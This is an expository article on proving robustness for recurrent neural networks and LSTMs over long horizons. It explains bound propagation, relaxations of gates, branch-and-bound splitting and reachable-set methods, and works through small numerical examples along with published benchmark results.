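# Robustness certificates for recurrent neural networks over long horizons

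## What a guarantee about a recurrent network says

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks when the order of the data matters, as in speech recognition, text, sensor readings and models of industrial plants. Because the hidden state feeds back into itself, a small change in an early input can die out, persist, or grow over thousands of later steps. A certificate is a checkable proof that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Its horizon is the number of steps over which the proof holds.

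Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, write the standard update as

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b).

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t and x_t is the input. The matrices W_h and W_x and the vector b are learned in training, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, applied to each coordinate separately. An output layer turns the state into an output, y_t = W_out h_t + b_out. Some applications use the output at every step, while others, such as a classifier that labels whole sentences, use only the last one. Because the weights are the same at every step, T steps of the network can be rewritten as a feedforward network with T layers that share weights, which is called unrolling.

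The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates to this design. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) describes an LSTM as keeping a second vector, the cell state, alongside h. At each step it computes three gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous h. One gate scales the old cell state, one scales the new content added to it, and one scales what passes from the cell state into h. When the gate on the old cell state stays near 1, the cell state keeps its contents for a long time. Gates make proofs harder because they add more nonlinear functions to every step, and products between them.

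### A network with one neuron

The smallest recurrent network has a single neuron and a single adjustable weight a:

h_{t+1} = tanh(a h_t + x_t).

The neuron's output is its state. With a = 0.5, no input and a starting state of 0.957, the state falls to 0.445, then 0.219, then 0.109. After ten steps it is below 0.001, so the starting state has almost no effect on the output by then.

With a = 2 and again no input, the state settles at about +0.957 from any positive start and about −0.957 from any negative start. These are the two nonzero solutions of h = tanh(2h). A state of exactly zero stays at zero, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards one of the other two values. The network therefore has one bit of memory, stored in the sign of its state. Proving that this bit survives small inputs forever takes an argument by induction. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant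 Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses induction to reduce recurrent problems to simpler non-recurrent ones.

One certificate for this neuron requires no computation. Because tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, the output stays in that range whatever the weight, inputs and horizon. This bound is true, but it can't show which bit the neuron holds, because +0.957 and −0.957 both satisfy it. A long horizon therefore does not by itself make a certificate strong. The bound must also be narrow compared with the range the output could cover anyway, or with the margin on which a decision depends.

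### The parts of a certificate

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem in the annual competition consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. For a recurrent network, the input condition needs more detail. A complete statement of the guarantee specifies the network, the set of starting states, the perturbation set (the input sequences that the proof covers), the property and the horizon.

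*Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial for Vanderbilt University's verification tool NNV, checks a network with one recurrent layer followed by ordinary layers that classify the final state. The script makes a sequence by repeating a single input vector at every step, and lets each copy vary independently by up to ε = 0.01. It checks whether the label stays the same, separately for horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, and each check returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". A "robust" result at 20 steps does not cover step 21. The newer version of the tool can cover all lengths between a minimum and a maximum, which is more useful for text or sensor data, but the range is still finite.

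The starting states are easy to overlook, and many analyses fix h_0 at one known value. Hamelbeck and Schiffer object to this on practical grounds, because a controller that restarts its model every time it plans never runs the model long enough for an error in h_0 to stop mattering. For the neuron with a = 2 and no input, h_0 determines the whole trajectory, so a proof about a start at +0.1 is no evidence about a start at −0.1.

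Guarantees also differ in how they measure the perturbation. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, allow every input x_t to change by up to ε. Hamelbeck and Schiffer instead stack the starting state and all the inputs into one vector and measure the length of the total change. A disturbance of size ε at each of T steps has total length ε√T. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 10,000 steps. If the total change is limited to ε, an adversary can change one input by ε only by leaving everything else unchanged. At the same ε, the per-step guarantee is therefore stronger. It also suits persistent noise, such as sensor error, while a limit on the total change suits a single jolt.

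Converting between total and per-step limits on the change in inputs can make a bound much looser. For the neuron with a = 0.5, the change in the state is at most about 1.155 times the total change in inputs and starting state, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. The factor is √(4/3), from summing the squares of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. For noise of 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps, this gives a valid bound of 1.155 on the change in the state, when no two states can differ by more than 2. A direct calculation shows that two runs from the same start never differ by more than 0.02, because each step at least halves the old difference and adds at most 0.01.

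### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Robust" and "stable" can each stand for several different claims about the same network:

- Outputs stay in a range: for every allowed input sequence, y_t lies in a given set at every step up to the horizon.
- The predicted label does not change: the class with the highest score on the original sequence keeps the highest score on every sequence in the perturbation set.
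- Total amplification has a limit: for any two input sequences, the change in output is at most L times the change in input. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant.
- Old differences fade: two runs with the same inputs and different starting states approach each other. When they do so exponentially fast, the property is contraction.

The one-neuron network shows that none of these can substitute for the others. Let the label be the sign of the final state. With a = 0.5, old differences fade quickly and amplification is small, yet a small input change can flip the label. If every input is 0.001, the state settles near +0.002, but lowering each input by 0.01 makes it settle near −0.018. With a = 2, a state near +0.957 keeps its sign under disturbances of 0.01 at every step, so the label is safe. But a run that began on the negative side never converges to that state, so the old difference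 persists.

Amplification takes more care, because it always has some limit over a finite horizon. For a = 2 and ten steps, the Lipschitz constant from inputs and starting state to the final state is about 1,182, and it roughly doubles with each further step. If two runs start at +0.000001 and −0.000001, after about 25 steps they are at the two opposite resting values, nearly a million times further apart than they began. Hamelbeck and Schiffer make the general point that when a perturbation's influence does not fade, the constant grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, so no single value works for all horizons. Amplification can also be large when influence fades. If the output of the forgetful neuron is multiplied by 1,000, old differences fade as fast as before, but every change in the output is 1,000 times larger.

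Control engineers have their own names for part of this, and Bonassi and colleagues distinguish two of them. Under input-to-state stability, bounded inputs keep the state bounded, and the starting state's influence on that bound dies away. Incremental input-to-state stability is stronger, because it also requires the effects of different starting states to vanish. The neuron with a = 2 has neither property, even though its output stays between −1 and 1. With no input it rests at ±0.957, whereas input-to-state stability would require it to return to zero.

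### Soundness, completeness and the limits of testing

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "verified" is complete.

Most verification methods for recurrent networks are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a network that is robust. Lin and Hong describe their own method this way and illustrate it with a hypothetical example. To prove that a label cannot change, their verifier computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and upper bounds on the scores of all the others. If the lower bound is 0.18 and the highest upper bound among the other classes is 0.21, the ranges overlap and the verifier cannot certify the label. A finer calculation on the same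 input splits the problem into two cases, with bounds of 0.23 against 0.19 in one and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, which proves that the network was robust on that input. Complete solvers exist for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer report that with functions such as tanh, the computation required rises steeply and completeness is lost. Verifiers for tanh networks and LSTMs can therefore be expected to return "unknown" for some inputs.

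Testing instead uses an attack, which searches the perturbation set for an input that breaks the property. Finding one disproves the property, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. This is why *POPQORN* (2019), an early verification framework for recurrent networks, separates methods that give a guarantee from methods that only attack. In *SoundnessBench* (2024), Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small feedforward networks to misclassify preselected inputs but classify nearby ones correctly. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the planted errors. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the errors were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly. Because these networks were trained to contain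 hard-to-find errors, the count doesn't estimate how often ordinary networks contain them, but it does show that a strong attack can find nothing even when errors exist.

Sampling misleads in the same direction when the goal is a number, because the largest amplification anyone has observed is only a lower bound on the true one. On a simulated system of water tanks, Hamelbeck and Schiffer's certified bound was about 1% above the best empirical estimate for short sequences and about 30% above it for longer ones. The true constant lies in that gap, and sampling alone would not have shown how wide the gap might be. If the statistics are explicit, samples can support a weaker claim, which allows for some violations where a certificate would rule them out. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the share of hidden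 states that violate a property, with a stated error and confidence.

Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues tested established verifiers on networks with planted errors, and versions of three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou) declared some of those networks verified. They traced the fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a shared library that silently made a wrong assumption about one type of layer. The library's developers have since fixed it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, but Ladner and colleagues include missing counterexamples in that count, so some of these tools may not have produced a false proof. Their overview of the benchmarks lists no recurrent network, though some benchmarks still lacked descriptions. Several of the tools accept recurrent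 networks, but the competition offers little evidence of how reliable they are on them.

Ladner and colleagues also point to a problem that fixing bugs would not solve. Many proofs assume that the network computes exactly with real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. This rounding hardly matters when a property holds by a wide margin, but it can matter close to a decision boundary. In a recurrent network, the rounding error also passes through the state into the next step.

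### Why long horizons are hard

The same feedback creates the main difficulty in proving a certificate, which must cover every step up to its horizon. A verifier rarely has the exact set of states that the network can reach at a given step, so it uses a larger set that is easier to describe and computes the next step from that. It therefore treats the extra states as if the network could reach them, and adds more at the next step.

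Suppose each step adds an error s to the bound on the one-neuron network, and the method uses only the fact that the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. After T steps the accumulated error is s(1 + a + a² + … + a^{T−1}). This stays below 2s for a = 0.5, but reaches about a million times s for a = 2 and T = 20. In the second case, an error of 0.000001 per step extends the bound from +0.957 to below zero. The method can then no longer determine which bit the neuron holds, even though the neuron still holds it reliably.

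Lin and Hong tested this on trained networks. They cut the first 50 test images into sequences, raised ε for each until plain bound propagation failed, and then tried their finer calculation at that ε. For tanh networks with 64 hidden neurons, the finer calculation certified 30 of the 50 when the sequences had 8 steps, and 4 of the 50 when they had 32. Fifty images is a small sample, and more computation might have certified more of them. The longest sequences in any of their experiments had 45 steps.

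## Bounding the outputs one step at a time

For a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one, so most techniques for verifying feedforward networks can be used. But the unrolled network receives new input at every layer, whereas earlier verifiers, as *POPQORN* points out, typically assumed that all the input enters at the first layer. The unrolled network is also deep. A network with 64 hidden neurons, run for 32 steps, unrolls into 2,048 neurons. The shared weights don't reduce the work, because the range of possible states differs from step to step and the verifier has to bound each range separately.

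### Boxes

The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Suppose each hidden neuron lies within some distance of a central value. Collect these distances, the half-widths, in a vector r, and let every input coordinate vary by up to ε. Before the activation function, the half-widths at the next step are

|W_h| r + ε |W_x| **1**,

where |W| stands for the matrix W without its minus signs and **1** is a vector of ones. The method then applies the activation function to both limits. This works for functions that never decrease, such as tanh and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs v when v is positive and 0 otherwise.

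Dropping the minus signs makes the bound loose, because effects that cancel in the network add up in the bound. For example, suppose the state is two numbers, each starting between −1 and 1, and each update rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies it by 0.9, with no input or activation function. Twenty rotations make two and a half turns, which bring the starting square back onto itself, so after 20 steps each number lies within 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of zero. Interval propagation only bounds each number to within about 125 of zero. Every entry of the update matrix has size 0.9/√2, so without the minus sign each row sums to 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, and the bound grows by 27% at every step.

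The difference comes from enclosing the set in an upright box at every step. After one step the true set is a square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state reaches, so the box around the result must be larger still. Specialists in interval arithmetic call this the wrapping effect. In a tanh network the limits would stop growing at −1 and 1, but by then they would carry no information.

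### Lines

The error disappears if the verifier multiplies the 20 matrices together before it computes any range, because their product multiplies the state by −0.12. Linear bound propagation applies this principle by writing each quantity as a linear function of earlier ones and leaving the range until the end. Activation functions are not linear, so the method encloses each one between two straight lines over the range of the neuron's possible inputs. This is a relaxation, since the region between the lines contains the curve and some points off it.

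For a ReLU whose input v ranges from l to u, there is nothing to relax if the range lies entirely on one side of zero. The output is then exactly v or exactly 0. If the range crosses zero, Lin and Hong use two parallel lines:

u v / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u v / (u − l) − l u / (u − l).

The last term is the offset between the lines. For the range [−0.04, 0.09] from the paper's running example, the slope is 0.09/0.13 ≈ 0.692 and the offset is 0.0036/0.13 ≈ 0.028.

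To see what the lines gain over boxes, let v have this range and feed two neurons. The first computes p = ReLU(v). The second has a bias of 1 and computes q = ReLU(v + 1), which equals v + 1 here because v + 1 is always positive. The next step uses the difference q − p, whose true range is 0.96 to 1. Interval propagation treats p and q as unrelated, with ranges [0, 0.09] and [0.96, 1.09], and gives 0.87 to 1.09 for the difference. Substituting the lines keeps the shared v:

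q − p ≥ (v + 1) − (0.692 v + 0.028) = 0.308 v + 0.972 ≥ 0.96

q − p ≤ (v + 1) − 0.692 v = 0.308 v + 1 ≤ 1.028.

The lower limit is exact, and the upper limit is too high by the offset. Because p is subtracted, the upper limit on the difference uses the lower line for p, and the lower limit uses the upper line.

### The full calculation

*POPQORN* applies this to a whole sequence in four stages:

1. Compute the range of each neuron's input at step 1 from the perturbation set.
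2. Enclose each activation function between two lines over that range.
3. Write each neuron's input at step 2 as a linear function of the previous state, substitute the lines, and find the extremes over the perturbation set. Fit new lines and repeat for every later step.
4. Treat the score of each class in the same way.

The substitution runs backwards from the quantity of interest to the inputs. For an upper bound on the score of class j, let c_T be row j of the output matrix W_out. Then, for t = T down to 1:

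- d_t is c_t with each entry multiplied by the slope of the line for that neuron, the upper line where the entry is positive and the lower line where it is negative;
- e_t is the sum of the entries of c_t, each multiplied by the intercept of the same line;
- c_{t−1} = d_t W_h.

After the last substitution the bound is linear in the inputs:

y_j ≤ c_0 h_0 + Σ_t (d_t W_x x_t + d_t b + e_t) + b_out,j.

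Only the maximum over the perturbation set remains. If x_t can be anywhere within ε of the original input x̄_t, the largest value of d_t W_x x_t is

d_t W_x x̄_t + ε ‖d_t W_x‖_q.

If ε limits the p-norm of the change, the norm on the right is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, ‖·‖_q is the sum of absolute values if ε limits every coordinate separately, and the Euclidean length if ε limits the Euclidean length of the change. Exchanging the two lines in the same recursion gives a lower bound.

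Long sequences cause trouble through the terms e_t. An offset that enters at step t reaches the output multiplied by c_t, which contains one factor of W_h and one set of slopes for every later step. Old offsets fade if those factors shrink vectors and grow geometrically if they stretch them, as in the one-neuron calculation with a = 2. Wider ranges also need lines that are further apart, and for a ReLU whose input lies in [−r, r], the offset is r/2. Loose bounds at one step therefore widen the ranges at the next, which makes the new offsets larger.

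Running time also increases with length. The bounds at step t need t rounds of substitution, so a sequence of T steps needs about T²/2 rounds. POPQORN finds the largest certifiable ε by binary search, repeating the whole calculation for each candidate because every range and line depends on ε. The resulting ε applies around one input sequence, whereas Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound the amplification of the unrolled network for all inputs at once.

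### What the first certificates showed

*POPQORN* tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by feeding images to networks in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For ordinary recurrent networks with 64 hidden neurons, the average certified change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0219 at 4 steps, 0.0131 at 7 and 0.0087 at 14. An attack on the same networks needed average changes of 0.296, 0.266 and 0.327 to alter the label. On average, the smallest change that alters the label lies between the certified figure and the attack figure. The ratio of the attack figure to the certified one grew from about 14 at 4 steps to about 38 at 14.

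The attack needed a change of roughly the same size at every length, so the ratio grew mainly because the certified radius shrank. This suggests that the bound loosens with length rather than that the networks become more fragile. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each length had its own network and the attack may have missed smaller harmful changes on the longer sequences.

The team also certified one step at a time, leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged. This suits text, where an attacker may want to alter a single word. In a question that the network classified as being about a location, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified radius, which fits a human reading of the sentence. On digits recorded as pen strokes, later points tolerated larger changes than earlier ones. The team attributes this to the fact that an early point affects the position of everything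 drawn after it.

In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in digit images cut into slices but explained it differently. An approximation error on the first slice passes through every later step, while an error on the last slice affects only the final one. Both explanations can be true. A small certified radius may reflect a sensitive network or a loose bound, and the radius alone is not enough to distinguish them.

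### Why gates are harder

For an LSTM, the verifier has to bound products as well as curves, because each of the three gates applies a sigmoid σ and multiplies the result by either the old cell state or the tanh of another quantity. These products are surfaces of the form σ(v) z or σ(v) tanh(z), and the verifier has to enclose each between two planes instead of two lines.

Even a plain product leaves a gap. Suppose a gate s lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the content z between −0.5 and 0.5. Then

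0.5 z − 0.05 ≤ s z ≤ 0.5 z + 0.05.

Both planes touch the surface at corners of the region. For planes of this form, the gap is half the product of the two widths, which here is 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1. The gap is tiny when both ranges are narrow, but it quadruples if both ranges double. An LSTM step contains three such products, and their outputs feed the next step.

The sigmoid and tanh inside the product make the surface neither convex nor concave, and Ryou and colleagues point out that no closed formula gives the best planes. POPQORN searched for them by gradient descent, separately for each product. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

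*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced this search with formulas. It represents the possible states as a zonotope, a set defined by a centre and a list of error terms, some of which affect several neurons at once. It bounds tanh between parallel lines that have the same slope as the chord joining the curve's two end points. For products, a first version bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, using planes like those in the example above. Each of these three bounds adds error, so the full version treats σ(v) tanh(z) as a single function, with nine cases that depend on where the ranges of v and z lie.

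The formulas made the calculation much faster on LSTMs. For a single-layer LSTM with 32 hidden neurons, tested on the pen-stroke data, the running time fell from 46.8 minutes to 2.7, and the average certified radius rose from 0.0152 to 0.0187. For a seven-layer LSTM, the running time fell from 1,523 minutes to 91, but the radius rose only slightly, from 0.0054 to 0.0056. On ordinary recurrent networks for the same pen-stroke data, the radii were up to about 1.9 times as large as POPQORN's, but the calculation was slower.

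Du and colleagues also certified an LSTM that detects malicious web addresses, which average 48 characters. The guarantee covers a change in the numerical representation of one character at a time, and they report a running time of 9,851 minutes, nearly seven days. Sequences of this length are easier to certify when one character changes than when there is noise at every step, because fewer inputs contribute to the final range.

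### Choosing planes for the result

Ryou and colleagues' tool, Prover, instead finds a lower plane for a product by sampling points on the surface and solving a small linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. This gives the plane that lies closest to the sampled points while staying below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between samples, so Prover computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. To find the violation, it checks the corners, the edges and any interior point where the slope of the difference between the surface and the plane is zero. The resulting plane is valid whichever points are sampled, though the sampling affects how tight it is.

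The plane that fits one product best doesn't always give the best final bound. Prover computes five candidate planes for each side of each surface and mixes them with weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of planes that all lie below a surface also lies below it, so any choice of weights gives a valid bound, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to suit the label being checked. In the team's small example, with one LSTM cell and two classes, the individually best planes gave a lower limit of −0.11 on the difference between the two scores, which was too low to prove the label. The mixed planes gave a lower limit of 0.01, which proves the label because it is above zero.

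Prover also bounds the difference between two scores directly, whereas POPQORN bounds each score separately. Bounding the difference lets shared terms cancel, as with p and q above.

POPQORN took 2,160 seconds on average to certify a 7-step LSTM against noise in the first slice of a digit image. Prover took 65 seconds with fixed planes and 348 with optimised ones, and certified larger changes both times. This comparison used only ten images. A larger test allowed changes of 0.01 per pixel in all slices at once. With optimised planes, Prover certified 91% of 100 correctly classified images for a 4-step LSTM and 63% for a 7-step LSTM with nearly the same accuracy.

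Using three LSTM layers instead of one, still at 4 steps, raised the share to 95% with optimised planes but lowered it from 89% to 65% with fixed ones. Ryou and colleagues suggest that the extra layers give the optimiser more weights to adjust. If so, depth does less harm when the verifier can adapt its relaxation to the property it is checking.

The speech experiments with Prover included the signal processing that comes before the network. On spoken digits, with sequences of about 15 steps and noise 80 decibels below the signal, Prover with fixed planes certified 70% of recordings. When intervals replaced linear bounds for the squares and logarithms in the signal processing, the share fell to 20%.

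However, the certified noise levels were very low. On a harder dataset with 35 spoken words, optimised planes certified 46% of recordings at −100 decibels, where the largest change is a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak. Standard 16-bit audio has 32,768 levels on each side of zero, so this change is smaller than one level. The result showed that a verifier could handle a speech system from end to end, but not that the system withstood audible noise.

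*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) chooses planes by combining the volume between them with a measure of area, and reports that giving volume slightly more weight improves verification accuracy.

### Splitting the problem

Besides using better planes to reduce the gap around a surface, we can split the range that the planes have to cover. In the example with p and q, we split the range of v at zero. In the negative half, p is 0, so q − p = v + 1 lies between 0.96 and 1. In the positive half, p equals v, so q − p is exactly 1. Combining the two halves gives the true range and removes the offset of 0.028.

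Each split can double the number of cases. A 64-neuron network unrolled over 32 steps has 2,048 neurons, and splitting all of them could produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ cases, so a practical method has to choose a few neurons to split.

Lin and Hong choose which neurons to split by attribution, an estimate from the network's gradients of how much each neuron contributes to the score of the predicted class. Among the neurons whose input range crosses zero, their method splits the five with the largest contributions, starting with the earliest time step. A split at an early step tightens the ranges at all later steps, which the method recomputes for each half. The method makes at most 31 splits, enough to split all five neurons in every branch (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). It certifies the sequence only if every branch passes.

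Attribution measures how much a neuron influences the score, but splitting an influential neuron gains little if its relaxation is already tight. Restricting splits to neurons whose ranges cross zero removes only some of these cases.

Lin and Hong limited the Euclidean length of the change at each step to ε, and raised ε from 0.005 towards 0.1 in increments of 0.001. They call a sample "recovered" if splitting certifies it at the first ε where plain bound propagation fails. If the plain method succeeds at 0.041 and fails at 0.042, success with splitting at 0.042 counts as a recovery, although the certified radius may have grown by only 0.001. The count therefore doesn't measure the share of images that are robust at some common radius, and the radius at which splitting starts can differ between samples and between lengths.

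The table below shows the recoveries for ReLU networks on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs that Lin and Hong reshaped into sequences. The second number in each cell is how many of the 50 samples the plain method failed on during the sweep.

| Hidden neurons | 8 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 of 43 | 16 of 47 | 16 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 64 | 32 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

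With 64 neurons, recovery fell from 32 samples at 8 steps to 12 at 32 steps, a smaller drop than for the tanh networks of the same size. With 16 neurons, it changed little after 12 steps. Lin and Hong attribute the overall decline to the fixed splitting budget, which removes a smaller fraction of the error in a longer sequence. In a 64-neuron network, five neurons are about 1% of the 512 at 8 steps and about 0.25% of the 2,048 at 32 steps. The decline therefore reflects the limit on splitting as well as the difficulty of long sequences.

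The pen-stroke sequences were longer. ReLU networks with 64 neurons recovered 10 of 50 samples at 30 steps and 3 of 50 at 45. Tanh networks with 128 neurons recovered none at 35 or 40 steps. Splitting helps tanh less reliably because the function is still curved in both halves, so the relaxation becomes tighter but never exact.

For LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two halves, because zero has no special role. Their LSTM tests stopped at 7 steps. With 8 hidden neurons, splitting recovered 38 of the 49 samples that had failed at 2 steps, and 15 of 50 at 7 steps. With 32 hidden neurons, it recovered 8 of 50 at 7 steps. Each further step adds relaxations for all the gates, so one split removes a smaller share of the total error.

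Lin and Hong acknowledge that other random seeds or retrained networks could change the results. The drop from 32 to 12 is large enough to take seriously, although it comes from one network at each length.

### Splitting at other points

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, had already developed a more general form of splitting, which became part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Branch-and-bound means bounding the outputs, splitting the cases that fail, and repeating until every case passes or time runs out. Their version, GenBaB, can split the inputs of any nonlinear operation, including the multiplications in an LSTM. It uses the same area measure to choose the split points, but computes them in advance and stores them in a table. This computation is done once per network and took 761 seconds for an LSTM.

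GenBaB also chooses neurons differently, using linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much each possible split would improve the final bound. This addresses the verifier's problem more directly than attribution does, though neither team compared the two rules. Only some perturbations lead to the negative half of a split, and GenBaB includes that condition as a constraint in the later calculation.

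The results on recurrent networks were modest. On Prover's 7-step LSTM for digits, with changes of 0.01 per pixel, Prover verified 63 of 100 images. α,β-CROWN verified 82 without splitting, and GenBaB raised this to 84. Most of the improvement over Prover therefore came from general-purpose bound propagation with optimised relaxations. An attack succeeded on 2 images, and the remaining 14 were neither verified nor successfully attacked.

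Colour photographs were much harder. Shi and colleagues trained two LSTMs on CIFAR10, with each image as a sequence of only 4 patches, and allowed changes of 1/255 per pixel. They removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that basic bound propagation could certify. Of the 100 that remained, GenBaB verified 20 for the LSTM with 32 hidden neurons and 14 for the one with 64, within 300 seconds per image. Without splitting, the figures were 16 and 9. On a small vision transformer, which has no recurrence, the same splitting method raised the number of verified images from 3 to 72.

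The 4-step and 7-step results also show that the difficulty of verifying a network depends on the dataset, the size of the perturbation and the training, as well as the number of steps. The horizon that one verifier reaches on digits is therefore a poor predictor of the horizon reachable on photographs or speech.

### When verification fails

These methods are incomplete, so when they fail to certify a label, the network may not be robust or the bound may be too loose. It is therefore unknown whether the network is robust on the 14 images of digits that neither GenBaB nor the attack could settle. Counting them as failures could understate the network's robustness, but there is no proof that would justify counting them as robust.

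Likewise, if a verifier certifies 20 steps and fails at 21, step 21 is not necessarily dangerous. The accumulated looseness in the bounds may have exceeded the margin between the scores. The certificate for 20 steps remains valid, and a tighter relaxation or more splitting may extend it without any change to the network.

Training the network differently can also help. Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 networks on attacked images because they consider networks without robust training impossible to verify unless ε is much smaller. In Du and colleagues' tests, training on attacked images raised the certified robustness of recurrent networks only slightly, while training against interval bounds raised it significantly. Interval bounds are the loosest of the methods here, but training a network to keep them narrow leaves less error for the verifier to remove.

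## Computing the set of reachable states

The calculations in the previous section bound the scores at the end of a sequence. Reachability analysis computes the set of states the network can be in at each step, so a verifier can check many properties against the same sets.

Suppose the network starts somewhere in a set H_0 and every input comes from a set X. The forward reachable set at step t contains every state that some start and some allowed inputs can produce:

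R_0 = H_0, R_{t+1} = { φ(W_h h + W_x x + b) : h in R_t, x in X }.

If R_t contains no bad state, no allowed run is in a bad state at step t. The backward reachable set P_t(B) is instead defined from a set B of bad states, and contains every starting state from which some allowed inputs lead into B after t steps.

In the one-neuron network with a = 2 and inputs within 0.01 of zero, the forward sets from a start at exactly zero are roughly ±0.01, ±0.03 and ±0.07 after one, two and three steps, and they grow until they include both resting values. If the bad states are the negative ones, a start below 0.005 can reach them in one step and a start below 0.0075 can reach them in two. This threshold approaches about 0.01 as the number of steps grows, so a start above that stays positive for all allowed inputs.

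Verifiers usually replace the exact sets with larger ones that contain them, called over-approximations. The network is safe at step t if an over-approximation of R_t contains no bad state, or if an over-approximation of P_t(B) contains no allowed start. An overlap is inconclusive because it may consist entirely of the extra states. To prove that a system can reach a goal, we need a set with no extra states. *Goal Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems* (2025) therefore uses under-approximations of backward sets, which contain only states that can reach the goal.

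### Describing a set

A box can't follow a rotation because its sides stay parallel to the axes. A zonotope, the kind of set that *Cert-RNN* uses, can. Its error terms are vectors called generators, added to a centre c:

{ c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_m g_m : every ξ_i between −1 and 1 }.

An upright square has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning it by 45 degrees changes the generators to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the tilted square exactly. In general, multiplying the set by a matrix W means multiplying the centre and each generator by W. The variables ξ_i stay the same, and the coordinates share them, so the description records how the coordinates vary together. A zonotope would represent the rotating square of the previous section exactly at all 20 steps.

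A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use star sets, which also have a centre and generators but allow any linear constraints on the variables:

{ c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m : C α ≤ d }.

With the generators of the upright square and the constraints α_1 ≥ 0, α_2 ≥ 0 and α_1 + α_2 ≤ 1, the set is a triangle. Star sets can represent every bounded convex polyhedron. To add a new input at each step, the verifier only has to add the two centres, join the two lists of generators and keep both sets of constraints. This gives the exact set of values of W_h h + W_x x + b, provided the input can vary independently of the state.

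Star sets are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. This is a problem for the neuron with one bit of memory. If its state may be near +0.957 or near −0.957, any convex set that covers both possibilities also contains zero. A hybrid zonotope solves this with extra variables that can only be −1 or 1. For example,

{ 0.957 ξ_b + 0.01 ξ_c : ξ_b is −1 or 1, ξ_c between −1 and 1 }

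consists of two short intervals with nothing between them. The general form allows any number of variables of both kinds and links them with linear equations. With m binary variables, it can describe up to 2^m separate pieces.

### One step through a ReLU

Matrices and biases cause no error in any of these representations, but activation functions need more work. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, give a small example with two neurons. The state (s_1, s_2) has s_1 between 0.1 and 0.2 and s_2 between 1 and 1.2, and the input x lies between −1 and 1. Before the ReLU, the new values are

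v_1 = 0.1 s_1 + 0.2 s_2 + 0.2 x − 0.2

v_2 = 0.3 s_1 − 0.4 s_2 − 0.1 x + 0.5.

As a star set, this has centre (0.035, 0.105) and generators (0.005, 0.015), (0.02, −0.04) and (0.2, −0.1), with each variable between −1 and 1. The range of v_1 is −0.19 to 0.26 and the range of v_2 is −0.05 to 0.26, so both cross zero. The exact method proceeds as follows:

1. Make two copies of the star. Add the constraint v_1 ≥ 0 to one and v_1 < 0 to the other.
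2. Leave the first copy alone, because the ReLU doesn't change positive values. In the second copy, the output of the neuron is 0, so set the first coordinate of the centre and of every generator to 0.
3. Treat v_2 in the same way in each copy. Where v_1 is negative, x must be below −0.05, which keeps v_2 above 0.055, and no split is necessary. The other copy splits in two.

The result is three stars. There is no fourth because v_2 is negative only if x is above 0.5, so the two values can't both be negative.

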